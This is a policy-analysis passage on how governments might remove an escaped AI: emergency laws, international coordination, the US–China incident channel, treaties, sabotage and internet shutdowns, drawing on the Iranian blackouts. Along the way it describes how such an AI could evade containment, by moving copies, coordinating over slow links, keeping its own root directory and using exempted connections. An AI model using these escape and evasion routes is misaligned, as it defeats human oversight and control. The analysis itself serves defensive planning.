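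Britain's ordinary law is similarly weak. According to Mondaq's article, British export controls might cover AI but would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. Britain's emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is much broader. It allows the King to make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister to make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and it must threaten serious damage, for example by killing people or by disrupting communications or supplies of money, water or energy.

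These regulations can ban activities and let officials confiscate or destroy property, so ministers could order any British data centre to stop its servers, whoever had developed the AI. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers must also show that existing law is not enough, and they did not use these powers even for COVID-19. The Communications Act 2003 lets a minister order the regulator to suspend a network provider to protect public safety or national security, which could disconnect a data centre but would not stop its servers.

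A member of Parliament has proposed a more specific power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq's article, the government could order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one. It would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. Because the amendment covers data centres, it is better suited to an escaped AI than Lieu's bill. However, the word "compromised" might not cover an AI that acted against its developer's wishes without having been hacked. The amendment is also unlikely to pass, because the government rejected a kill switch in September.

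China's law puts fewer obstacles in the way of a shutdown. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary measures, such as restricting network communications in a particular area, on grounds of national security, public order and the handling of major incidents. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve them. Separate rules from 2023 allow regulators to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the law. Chinese companies are unlikely to persuade a court to block an order from the country's highest officials, so Beijing could probably move faster than Washington or Brussels. However, restricting a region's network affects everyone in it, and the AI's servers would still be running when the restriction ended.

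None of these governments has much power over machines abroad. When Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers in July, neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government could have switched that copy off.

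## Whether countries would act together

If every copy of an AI runs in one country, that country's government can shut it down without help from others. But an AI that can move between countries needs only one place with suitable chips and electricity, and a government that will not or cannot act against it, to keep running.

### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard illustration of a weakest-link problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Each resident of a low-lying island builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. In a storm, water comes over the lowest section, so whoever built it determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer contrasted this with "best-shot" tasks, such as shooting down a missile, where one success is enough.

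An uncontrolled AI poses both kinds of problem. Finding it is closer to a best-shot task, because one country's investigators can find it and tell everyone else. If ten countries each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing it within a day, at least one would notice it 99.9 per cent of the time.

Removing the AI would require every country with a copy on its territory to act. If there are ten such countries and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of acting, the chance that all ten act is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For twenty countries, it is about 12 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten act, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of acting.

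In practice, governments would look at much of the same evidence and watch one another, so their decisions would be correlated. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence is convincing, and each country has a 99 per cent chance of acting if it is and a 54 per cent chance if it is not. Each country's overall chance of acting is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten act is now about 72 per cent.

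| Countries that must act | Decisions independent | Evidence partly shared, as above | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 84% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% | 90% |

One drawback of correlated decisions is a higher chance that no government acts. If each of the ten governments has a one-in-ten chance of not acting, the chance that none acts is one in ten if they all decide alike, but one in ten billion if they decide independently. Governments that relied on the same few companies for evidence could all miss the same AI or all be misled by the same false alarm.

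Rivalry can also lead countries to make opposite decisions. If two rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of acting, the chance that both act is 50 per cent if they always make the same decision, 25 per cent if they decide independently, and zero if each acts only when the other does not.

Partial participation would still help, although these sums count it as failure. If nine countries out of ten removed their copies, the AI would probably lose most of its machines, and the nine could watch or block traffic from the tenth. They would have to keep doing so because the AI could spread again. Scott Barrett, another economist, describes the same situation with smallpox in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As long as the disease survived anywhere, every other country had to go on vaccinating. The last naturally caught case of its deadlier form was in Bangladesh in 1975, and the last of any form was in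 Somalia in 1977, so other countries' savings from ending vaccination depended on health workers in some of the world's poorest countries.

The eradication of smallpox is an encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and the United States supported it during the Cold War. But the campaign's intensified phase took a decade, and governments might have only days to stop an uncontrolled AI.

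Shutting down an AI may also require the cooperation of fewer governments than there are countries where it is running, because American cloud companies can control many of their foreign data centres from the United States. The US government could order those companies to delete the copies in those data centres. It would need other governments' help with computers that belong to local companies, universities or armed forces.

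### Reasons to help and reasons to hold back

Hirshleifer found that people have less incentive to shirk in a weakest-link task, where the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, than in an ordinary joint project. Shutting down an escaped AI is a weakest-link task because a country that leaves it running undoes the others' work and remains exposed to the AI itself, whereas a country that cuts its carbon emissions too little still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

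Governments are less tempted to shirk, but they may still not act if they doubt that the others will. Suppose a shutdown costs a country *C*, and it gains *B* only if every other country acts too. If *q* is the chance that all the others act, the country should act when *q* × *B* is greater than *C*. With nine other countries that are each 90 per cent likely to act, *q* is about 39 per cent, so *B* must be at least about 2.6 times *C*. With nineteen others, it must be at least about 7.4 times *C*. When one government hesitates, the others have more reason to hesitate too.

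The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game with this structure on students in 1990. Each player chose a level of effort, and everyone's payment depended on the lowest level anyone in the group chose. Nearly all the pairs who kept the same partner settled on the highest effort, while groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest within ten rounds. The game probably exaggerates how easily cooperation would collapse, because governments can talk to one another, which the students could not, and a country that removes copies from its own territory gets some protection even if others fail. It still suggests that an agreement between two or three major powers would be much easier to sustain than one among twenty states.

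Fear of the AI is the strongest reason to cooperate, and the Chinese government has shown some sign of taking the danger seriously. Two of its ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's export-control list, partly out of concern that AI might escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Export controls also serve China's commercial and strategic interests, so that concern may not be the main reason for the proposal.

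The most obvious reason for governments not to cooperate is suspicion of each other's motives. China would have some reason to treat an American request to close data centres as an attack on its industry, because the United States already restricts Chinese access to computing power. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the Commerce Department recently extended its restrictions to chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The United States could make its request more credible by closing its own data centres first, since a ruse would then be expensive. It would also have to share evidence, which might reveal its intelligence agencies' methods or the capabilities of American models.

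If governments cannot tell which machines are infected and have to close whole data centres, a country might also gain an advantage by keeping its own running. It could keep training models and serving customers while its rivals were offline. The Internet Governance Project's objection to a pause, that each state would gain by cheating, would then apply to the shutdown as well. Each government would have to give up less if investigators could identify the AI's copies more precisely.

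Costs would also fall unequally. Suppose that removing the AI is worth 100 to each of ten countries, and that the shutdown costs nine of them 20 each and the tenth 120. Together they would gain 1,000 and lose 300, but the tenth would lose 20 by taking part. If each of the other nine paid the tenth 3, it would gain 7 overall and each of them would still gain 77. Donors did something like this in the smallpox eradication campaign, paying about $100 million of its roughly $300 million cost.

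Compensation would be harder to arrange within hours. The tenth country might exaggerate its costs, and if the AI had come from an American laboratory, other governments might reasonably object to paying anything. If governments had agreed on a fund or a liability rule beforehand, they would at least not have to negotiate while the AI spread.

### Preparing against China or working with it

Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises said the cyberattack would be an act of war if China was behind it, and would require an assertive response to pre-empt China elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks before it spread. They considered it very difficult to mobilise against China and collaborate closely with it at the same time.

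Better evidence would reduce this problem but might not remove it. Officials who were 70 per cent sure that an AI was responsible would still face a 30 per cent chance of sharing their plans with the attacker. They could begin with measures that made sense in either case, such as better protecting military communications. Even these might alarm Beijing if it did not know why the Americans were taking them.

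Players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. But if the United States moved forces as a deterrent, Chinese commanders could mistake the move for preparations to attack.

In all four runs, the players said China's cooperation would be vital against a rogue AI and wanted a back channel to Beijing. They wanted it set up beforehand, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. But all the players took the roles of American officials, so the exercises did not test whether Beijing would answer, believe what it heard or ask for something in return.

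### The channel agreed in September

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create such a channel. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could tell the other about AI incidents that affected national security, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication.

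*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, but the leaders did reach a looser understanding. A White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the dialogue and the channel but kept the usual term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that Washington said the next exchange would take place "by November", while Beijing said "in November".

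These differences in wording are minor, but neither announcement says what counts as an incident, which is a more serious omission. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. A government can do that only if it knows about the incident, so the channel depends on how quickly companies detect incidents and report them to their own governments. In July, a hotline to Beijing would not have helped before OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, because nobody in Washington knew what to report.

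The channel still appeared unfinished in November. EconoTimes describes it as planned, and *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. Work on trade had gone further. A joint Board of Trade that came out of the leaders' May summit first met on 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

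After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

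Even a detailed version of that promise would barely apply to an escaped AI. Governments can promise to keep a person involved in their own military decisions, but an AI outside their control would not need their approval to act.

Xi publicly called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it imposes no rules. That probably made it easier to agree on, but it also means the channel would be only a small part of a joint shutdown.

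The September announcements do not commit either government to shut down an AI, admit inspectors, share evidence or even report a particular event. War on the Rocks points out that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. With a working channel, Beijing could learn about an uncontrolled AI in minutes instead of days, but Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the message and act on it.

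### The record of hotlines

The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. War on the Rocks describes how Washington used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The two countries added centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks in 1987, and the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013. In 2016 President Obama used this link to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. That message got through, but for a warning about a shared danger to work, the other side must also want to help.

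Military contacts between Washington and Beijing have been less dependable. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. In these cases Beijing showed displeasure by withholding contact when Washington most wanted to talk.

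This would be a serious weakness if an AI escaped during a dispute over Taiwan. It might matter less if the AI was also attacking China, because Chinese officials would then want information too. The channel would be harder to suspend in a political quarrel if technical staff ran it and used it routinely. However, Russia stopped sharing military information in 2023 under a European confidence-building agreement that had required routine exchanges for decades, according to War on the Rocks.

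A new working group of the American and Chinese armed forces on crisis communication and prevention first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News reports that the meeting followed a September agreement to finish preparing a memorandum on the subject, but that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific arrangements. The group could help prevent commanders from misreading each other's movements during an AI emergency, which was one of the dangers in RAND's exercises.

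Relations between the United States and China could easily worsen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think that new American restrictions on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain them. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times, although Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A channel that depended on the two leaders' friendship might not survive a change in that friendship or in either government.

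### What happened in earlier emergencies

No country has had to ask its rivals to remove an escaped AI, but governments and companies have dealt with other threats that spread across borders. Computer worms are the closest technical comparison, but early reporting of disease outbreaks is a better test of whether governments share bad news.

The **Conficker** worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of web addresses, 250 in early versions, and checked them for instructions from the worm's makers. Researchers worked out how to predict the list, and a coalition of companies, researchers and internet organisations began registering or blocking the addresses in advance. In spring 2009 a new version began generating 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The coalition then had to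 seek help from domain registries worldwide, and it got widespread cooperation within weeks.

The coalition's own review found that it had largely prevented Conficker's makers from controlling the infected computers. But it had failed to clean them, and millions were still infected at the end of 2010. The makers had also sent out one update in April 2009, because infected machines could pass it directly to one another. The review found that private organisations had contained Conficker with little government involvement.

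The Conficker case shows that people in many countries can cooperate quickly without a treaty, but it is weak evidence that they would do so against an AI. Blocking a web address costs a registry almost nothing, while closing a data centre can cost its owner and customers a great deal. Conficker also needed instructions from its makers, so cutting it off from them made it much less dangerous, whereas an autonomous AI could continue without instructions.

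Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to distribute other malicious software. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine, seized control of the servers that ran it. In April they used that control to remove Emotet from infected machines around the world, including in countries that had taken no part in the operation. So a few capable states can sometimes make up for weaker ones.

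However, the police operation against Emotet followed nearly two years of investigation, and criminals rebuilt the network that November. The police had removed Emotet's files but had not caught everyone who could make new ones. An AI would be similarly hard to shut down for good if anyone kept a copy of its weights.

**COVID-19** tested a binding rule in the International Health Regulations, which requires countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a public notice by the city's health authorities and from online reports, and had to ask China to confirm it. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but a Chinese scientist's team and an Australian colleague published the first sequence only on 11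 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

That confirmation came 20 days after the public notice. Better reporting would have solved only part of the problem, because other governments were also slow to act after the warning. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen.

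Any government, not just China's, has reasons to keep quiet. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. If a country promptly reported an uncontrolled AI, others might similarly block its network traffic or stop buying its AI services. Some of those measures might be necessary for containment, so governments can't promise to avoid them all, but they could promise technical help and compensation to the country that gave the warning.

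In these cases, how much participants stood to lose seems to have mattered more than whether they were legally required to act. Registries helped voluntarily when they had little to lose, but China did not report damaging news quickly even though it was legally required to report. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and an AI already doing visible harm in every major country would create much more pressure to act than Conficker or Emotet did.

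### A treaty agreed in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has proposed a much more demanding arrangement. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more powerful general-purpose AI until it could proceed safely. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times the upper limit.

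Members would also have to keep any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Because members would not trust one another, inspectors would track chips and verify how their owners used them. The draft would prohibit research that made dangerous AI easier to build or the agreement harder to verify.

The agreement is meant to prevent a dangerous AI, but it would also help governments shut one down. They would already know where most of the capable hardware was, and have inspectors who could reach it and some experience of working together. A Chinese official who received an American warning could ask inspectors whether American data centres had really closed. This would address much of the suspicion that makes a joint shutdown difficult.

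Under the agreement, an AI could still run in a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one copy of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. That copy would have little computing power, and the AI would need many such clusters to act on a large scale. The agreement would therefore restrict the AI without guaranteeing its removal.

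Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, researchers could match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model with 10²⁴ operations after 14 months to a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. But inspectors would find it much harder to monitor research than to count chips, and the research restrictions would interfere with legitimate science.

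The biggest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt such an agreement, and Trump's opposition to global rules in November suggests that the United States is far from adopting one. The Internet Governance Project's objections about cheating and surveillance also apply fully here.

Governments could make a narrower agreement, perhaps promising only to preserve evidence, admit a small technical team and isolate specified machines after an independent body had confirmed an escape. This would do nothing to stop dangerous development, which is MIRI's main concern, but it would require much less of each country and would deal directly with an AI that had already escaped.

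### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies more on threats. It argues that a state will try to sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears that the project will give the rival overwhelming power or escape control, so each side should expect a reckless bid for dominance to fail. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run, then escalate to physical attacks on data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that states make the sequence of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

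The same logic could apply to a government that refused to shut down copies of an escaped AI. In the earlier example, the tenth country would lose 20 by taking part. The other nine could pay it more than that or threaten to attack it. If it expected to lose 200 in an attack, it would take part if it thought the chance of one was even slightly above 10 per cent. Threats can therefore work when a country refuses because of what it would lose. They also need no treaty, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the capacity for sabotage already exists.

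But sabotage is much better at delaying the training of a model than at eliminating one that has escaped. An attack on a training centre may destroy months of work that exists nowhere else, but if a finished model is running in many places, an attack on one of them destroys only the copy there. If the AI noticed the attack, it might also move its remaining copies.

Attackers would need good information too. During the Cold War, a state could usually tell whether its rival had launched a nuclear missile. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is running an uncontrolled AI, an ordinary business service or a secret military project, so a state could attack another country over a false alarm. A state that feared such attacks would have good reason to spread out and hide its data centres, which would make a later shutdown harder.

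Deterrence is also least credible against the countries whose cooperation matters most. The United States might threaten a small state that hosted a few servers, but attacking Chinese data centres would risk war between nuclear powers. A covert cyberattack would also be risky, because during an AI emergency Chinese officials could mistake it for the AI's work, or mistake the AI's own attacks for American sabotage. Players in RAND's game struggled with this kind of uncertainty even without a deliberate sabotage campaign.

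Some governments would fail to act because they did not know that a copy of the AI was running on their territory or had nobody who could remove it. Threatening them would achieve little. They would need technical evidence, investigators and perhaps replacement equipment, just as poorer countries needed vaccine and money to eradicate smallpox.

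## Shutting down the internet to contain an AI

Once an AI is running in dozens of countries, governments may be unable to reach every copy in time. They could instead try to cut the connections between the copies, most drastically by shutting down the internet worldwide. A shutdown would be intended to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and existing copies from coordinating. It would also cut the AI off from any bank accounts, rented servers or hacked equipment it was using remotely.

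*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines whether shutting down the internet could contain an AI. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who studies technology and national security, considered only measures that might have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that an AI had spread around the world or soon would, and that officials had concluded that a catastrophe was likely and imminent. He calls his analysis preliminary. Gruetzemacher, who gives a similar account of containment and eradication, was one of the paper's peer reviewers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

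### How complete a shutdown would have to be

An AI needs far more network capacity to copy itself than to coordinate its copies. The table shows how long it would take to send the hypothetical one-terabyte model described earlier and a 20-gigabyte model small enough to run on a powerful home computer.

| Connection speed | One-terabyte model | 20-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, as in a data centre | 13 minutes | 16 seconds |
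| 100 megabits a second, as with home broadband | 22 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second, as on a poor mobile connection | 93 days | 44 hours |

Even the slowest of these connections can send a page of written instructions, about five kilobytes, in a twentieth of a second. An incomplete shutdown could therefore almost stop a large model from spreading online and still leave its copies able to coordinate. The copies might not need to communicate much, because they share the same weights and would tend to respond to events in similar ways. They could also have agreed on a plan beforehand. A human accomplice could also carry a terabyte of data across a border on a pocket-sized drive.

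An internet shutdown would work best against an agent that depends on a distant provider's chips, but the provider could stop that agent without taking anyone else offline.

### How the internet fits together

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, owned by organisations such as phone companies, cloud providers and universities. Every machine that others can reach directly has a numerical address. Each network announces which addresses it can deliver data to, and neighbouring networks pass this information on. This process, called routing, follows shared rules known as the Border Gateway Protocol. No single organisation controls all the routes, and if one disappears, the networks switch to another if one is available. The largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, can reach the entire internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another without charge,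 and they carry much of the long-distance traffic.

People mostly use names, such as a website's, rather than numerical addresses. The domain name system translates each name into its address through a chain of directories. The root servers, at the top of the chain, show where to find the directories for endings such as ".com". Computers further down the chain store recent answers to save time.

Networks also need physical connections. Many meet at internet exchange points, buildings where they plug into shared equipment and swap traffic. Large companies often connect to each other privately instead. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that travels between continents, and satellites carry a little.

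### Three ways to shut it down

Vermeer considers acting on the routes, the names and the physical connections. He thinks governments could combine all three.

**Routing.** If every Tier 1 provider stopped announcing its routes at the same moment, most of the internet would become unreachable. For this to contain an AI, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all of these companies at once, and the companies would have to be able to stop routing quickly. Most Tier 1 providers are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes an official list of them. Other networks' monitoring systems might also treat the sudden loss of routes as a fault and automatically try to reverse it. Finally, the AI would have to be unable to find enough capacity through smaller networks. Vermeer especially doubts this last condition, because a very capable system might set up new routes through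 machines it already controlled.

**Names.** The domain name system has 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run from nearly 2,000 locations. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the easiest of the three routes, although the United States would still need control of all 12 organisations at once. Other computers would go on using stored answers at first, but he estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. However, an AI could keep its own copy of the root directory, as some network administrators already do. It could also save the numerical addresses of other copies of itself and stop using names.

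The United States could thus come closest to switching off the domain name system, which is the part of the internet that an AI could most easily do without. People would lose access to websites and email, while the AI might need only a short list of numeric addresses to reach other machines. The loss could interrupt a weaker AI that relied on ordinary software to find those machines, but officials would probably have less disruptive ways to stop it.

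**Physical connections.** The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, counts more than 1,500 active internet exchange points. A stricter count, which requires more than one connected network, still finds over 1,000. More than 600 undersea cables were in use or planned in early 2025. Traffic is very unevenly distributed, so closing a small share of these sites would disrupt most of it. Vermeer nevertheless considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help. Thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites, with the agreement of almost every government. Private links, satellites and connections within each country would remain.

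He expects physical disconnection to slow the AI's traffic rather than stop it. This could still help a lot against a large model, which might need weeks to cross an ocean over the remaining connections. It would help much less against a small model or copies already in place.

Each method depends on organisations outside the United States, so Vermeer concludes that a government acting alone and at short notice would probably fail. He thinks planning with other countries beforehand would give it better options. Those countries would face the weakest-link problem, because any large network that stayed connected could carry the AI's traffic.

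Much of this argument depends on how capable the AI is. An AI that can rebuild routes across damaged networks is far more capable than one that can only hack into badly protected servers, and Vermeer has no experiment that shows where the line between them falls. His doubts about control, redundancy and speed do not depend on the AI's abilities, and national shutdowns provide evidence on all three.

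### What happened in Egypt and Iran

Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect on the night of 27 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Within about half an hour, most of the country's networks were unreachable from the rest of the internet. Iran's government cut off its population's internet access twice in 2026, first during mass protests in January and again after American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February.

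| Shutdown | How fast | How complete | How long | What stayed connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Most networks in about half an hour | Roughly nine networks in ten | About 5 days | One provider for the first three days, calls to foreign modems, cables passing through Egypt |
| Iran, January 2026 | 2 hours 15 minutes | Traffic at less than 1% of normal | 10 to 19 days, depending on what counts as recovery | A few permitted users and services |
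| Iran, February to May 2026 | Traffic fell on the first day, with a fuller cut by the second | About 1% of the usual machines visible from abroad | 87 days | Permitted users, a domestic network, some companies with foreign connections |

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combined public measurements with data from a company that carries traffic to Iran. Ordinary traffic began to fall at 16:30 Universal Time on 8 January and had nearly stopped by 18:45. About 3 per cent of checks from outside Iran still got a response, which might have been measurement error or connections reserved for the government. Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, reported in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* that traffic fell to a fraction of 1 per cent of its earlier level. It saw brief recoveries on 21 and 25 January and a stronger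 one on 27 January. By its count, the two shutdowns together took up much of the quarter (Cloudflare, 2026).

Two hours is fast for a government, but it is long enough for a single machine on a data-centre connection to send ten copies of the one-terabyte model. An AI watching for signs of a shutdown would also have had a warning. Iran's state telecoms company withdrew the routes for a newer, little-used type of internet address at 11:42, seven hours before the blackout was nearly total. Filterwatch (2026), a group that monitors Iranian internet policy, describes the shutdown as an operation "signaled hours in advance". Egypt shut down its internet faster and with less notice.

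Iran was also unusually well prepared. Its connections to the outside world have passed through two main gateways for decades, and the state telecoms company carries most of the traffic. According to Aceto and colleagues, the government controls all the major telecoms operators in one way or another. The government also had experience from a shutdown of about six days in 2019, night-time mobile cuts in 2022 and a partial blackout during the war with Israel in June 2025. The 2025 blackout cut international traffic by about 90 per cent, but millions of people kept some access to the global internet. Few democracies have comparable gateways, and a government that had to instruct hundreds of private companies would probably take longer and miss more connections.

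### What got through

In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) measured both Iranian shutdowns using daily scans of the internet, routing records, and their own checks from five cities outside Iran. Before the shutdowns, about 935,000 Iranian machines were visible from abroad. For two weeks in March and April, only 10,000 to 11,000 were visible, and on the lowest day about 3,700 were actively responding.

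Most of the machines that stayed visible were part of infrastructure, such as the central systems of mobile networks, state networks and data centres. On the day when the fewest machines responded, three cloud and hosting networks accounted for over 60 per cent of them. Such computers would suit an AI looking for somewhere to run. However, a machine that answers a scan may not be able to send large files, and some of these machines were not in Iran.

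Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the routes and found that outsiders reached ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, almost entirely through its sites abroad, so the gateway could not block that traffic. An Iranian video company sent about a quarter of its routes through a British-based network, and the government could not block those addresses without also disrupting the network's other customers. A country that tried to cut off an AI could similarly overlook machines whose traffic never crossed its border controls, or decide that blocking them would harm too many other people.

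The government left the largest gaps deliberately. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists what it had reconnected while the January blackout was still largely in place: its own websites, approved news outlets, financial institutions, shops, communication tools, and some health and education services. By the second shutdown, officials had a system for giving selected people and companies full access. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic for the network-monitoring company Kentik, found in *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) that permitted traffic was orders of magnitude greater than during the ten days of complete shutdown in January, and was still growing after 48 days. State-backed phone companies were by then selling a "Pro Internet" service to approved customers. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* reports that the government had to crack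 down on people who shared their permitted connections.

Governments that shut down the internet to stop an AI would face the same pressure to make exceptions. Hospitals, banks and power companies would ask for them in the first hours, and most of the requests would be reasonable. But the AI could possibly use any connection left open, particularly if it had already broken into the organisation that asked for it. Iran allowed more exceptions over time because a total blackout was too disruptive to sustain. If other governments did the same, an AI that could wait might have more connections to use in the third month of a shutdown than on the first day.

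Iran also kept a domestic network running for much of the time. It cut this network and many phone services at the start of the January shutdown, but relied on the network during the longer shutdown to keep government and essential services working. If an AI had several copies inside a country, a domestic network like this would let them keep coordinating and spreading. A government could prevent that by cutting domestic connections too, but doing so would harm its own people much more.

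Longer shutdowns are possible. Madory notes that Libya's lasted nearly six months in 2011, though Libya had only about a fifteenth of Iran's present population. But those governments wanted to silence people and could succeed even if a few skilled users got through, whereas a government trying to contain an AI might fail if a single copy got through.

### Checking that other countries have disconnected

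Countries that agreed to disconnect together would want proof that the others had done it. Iran's 2026 shutdown suggests that such proof would be hard to get. When Egypt disconnected in 2011 and Iran in 2019, anyone watching global routing could see their routes disappear. In 2026 Iran left most of its routes in place and discarded the data at the gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that between 80 and 88 per cent of Iran's address blocks were still announced to the world throughout the shutdown, so monitoring routes alone would have shown almost no sign of it.

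Scans could also mislead in the other direction. After each shutdown ended, the number of visible Iranian machines rose to about 3.6 times its original level. Nearly all of the increase was false, because a device at the gateway was sending automatic replies for about three million addresses, many of which had no machine behind them. A government that saw only these figures might have thought Iran was better connected than before the shutdown.

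Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka established what had happened by comparing their three methods, so outsiders can verify a shutdown to some extent. But they needed months of data and could not observe Iran's domestic network. Inspectors who could visit the gateways would provide much faster and stronger evidence, which is one practical reason to agree on inspections before an emergency.

### Fighting an AI without the internet

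Each of Vermeer's three methods would contain an AI but not eradicate it, so people would still have to find and delete its copies without the internet. Security teams normally use the internet to share evidence, distribute fixes and log in to remote machines. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible partly by sharing what they had found, and a shutdown would have made even that difficult.

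Accidents at two companies show how quickly losing a network can hamper the people trying to restore it. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance took Facebook off the internet for about six hours. Its engineers lost many of the tools they needed to fix the fault, and physical security at its data centres slowed them down when they went in person. In July 2022 the Canadian phone company Rogers lost its network for about a day. Its staff struggled to reach one another in the first hours because they depended on Rogers phones and internet service.

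Governments could prepare by giving response teams radios, satellite phones, a separate network, printed contact lists and stored copies of their software. Some armed forces and emergency services already have systems that do not use the public internet. The separate network would need its own cables, passwords and suppliers, because otherwise the shutdown might disable it or the AI might already have access to it.

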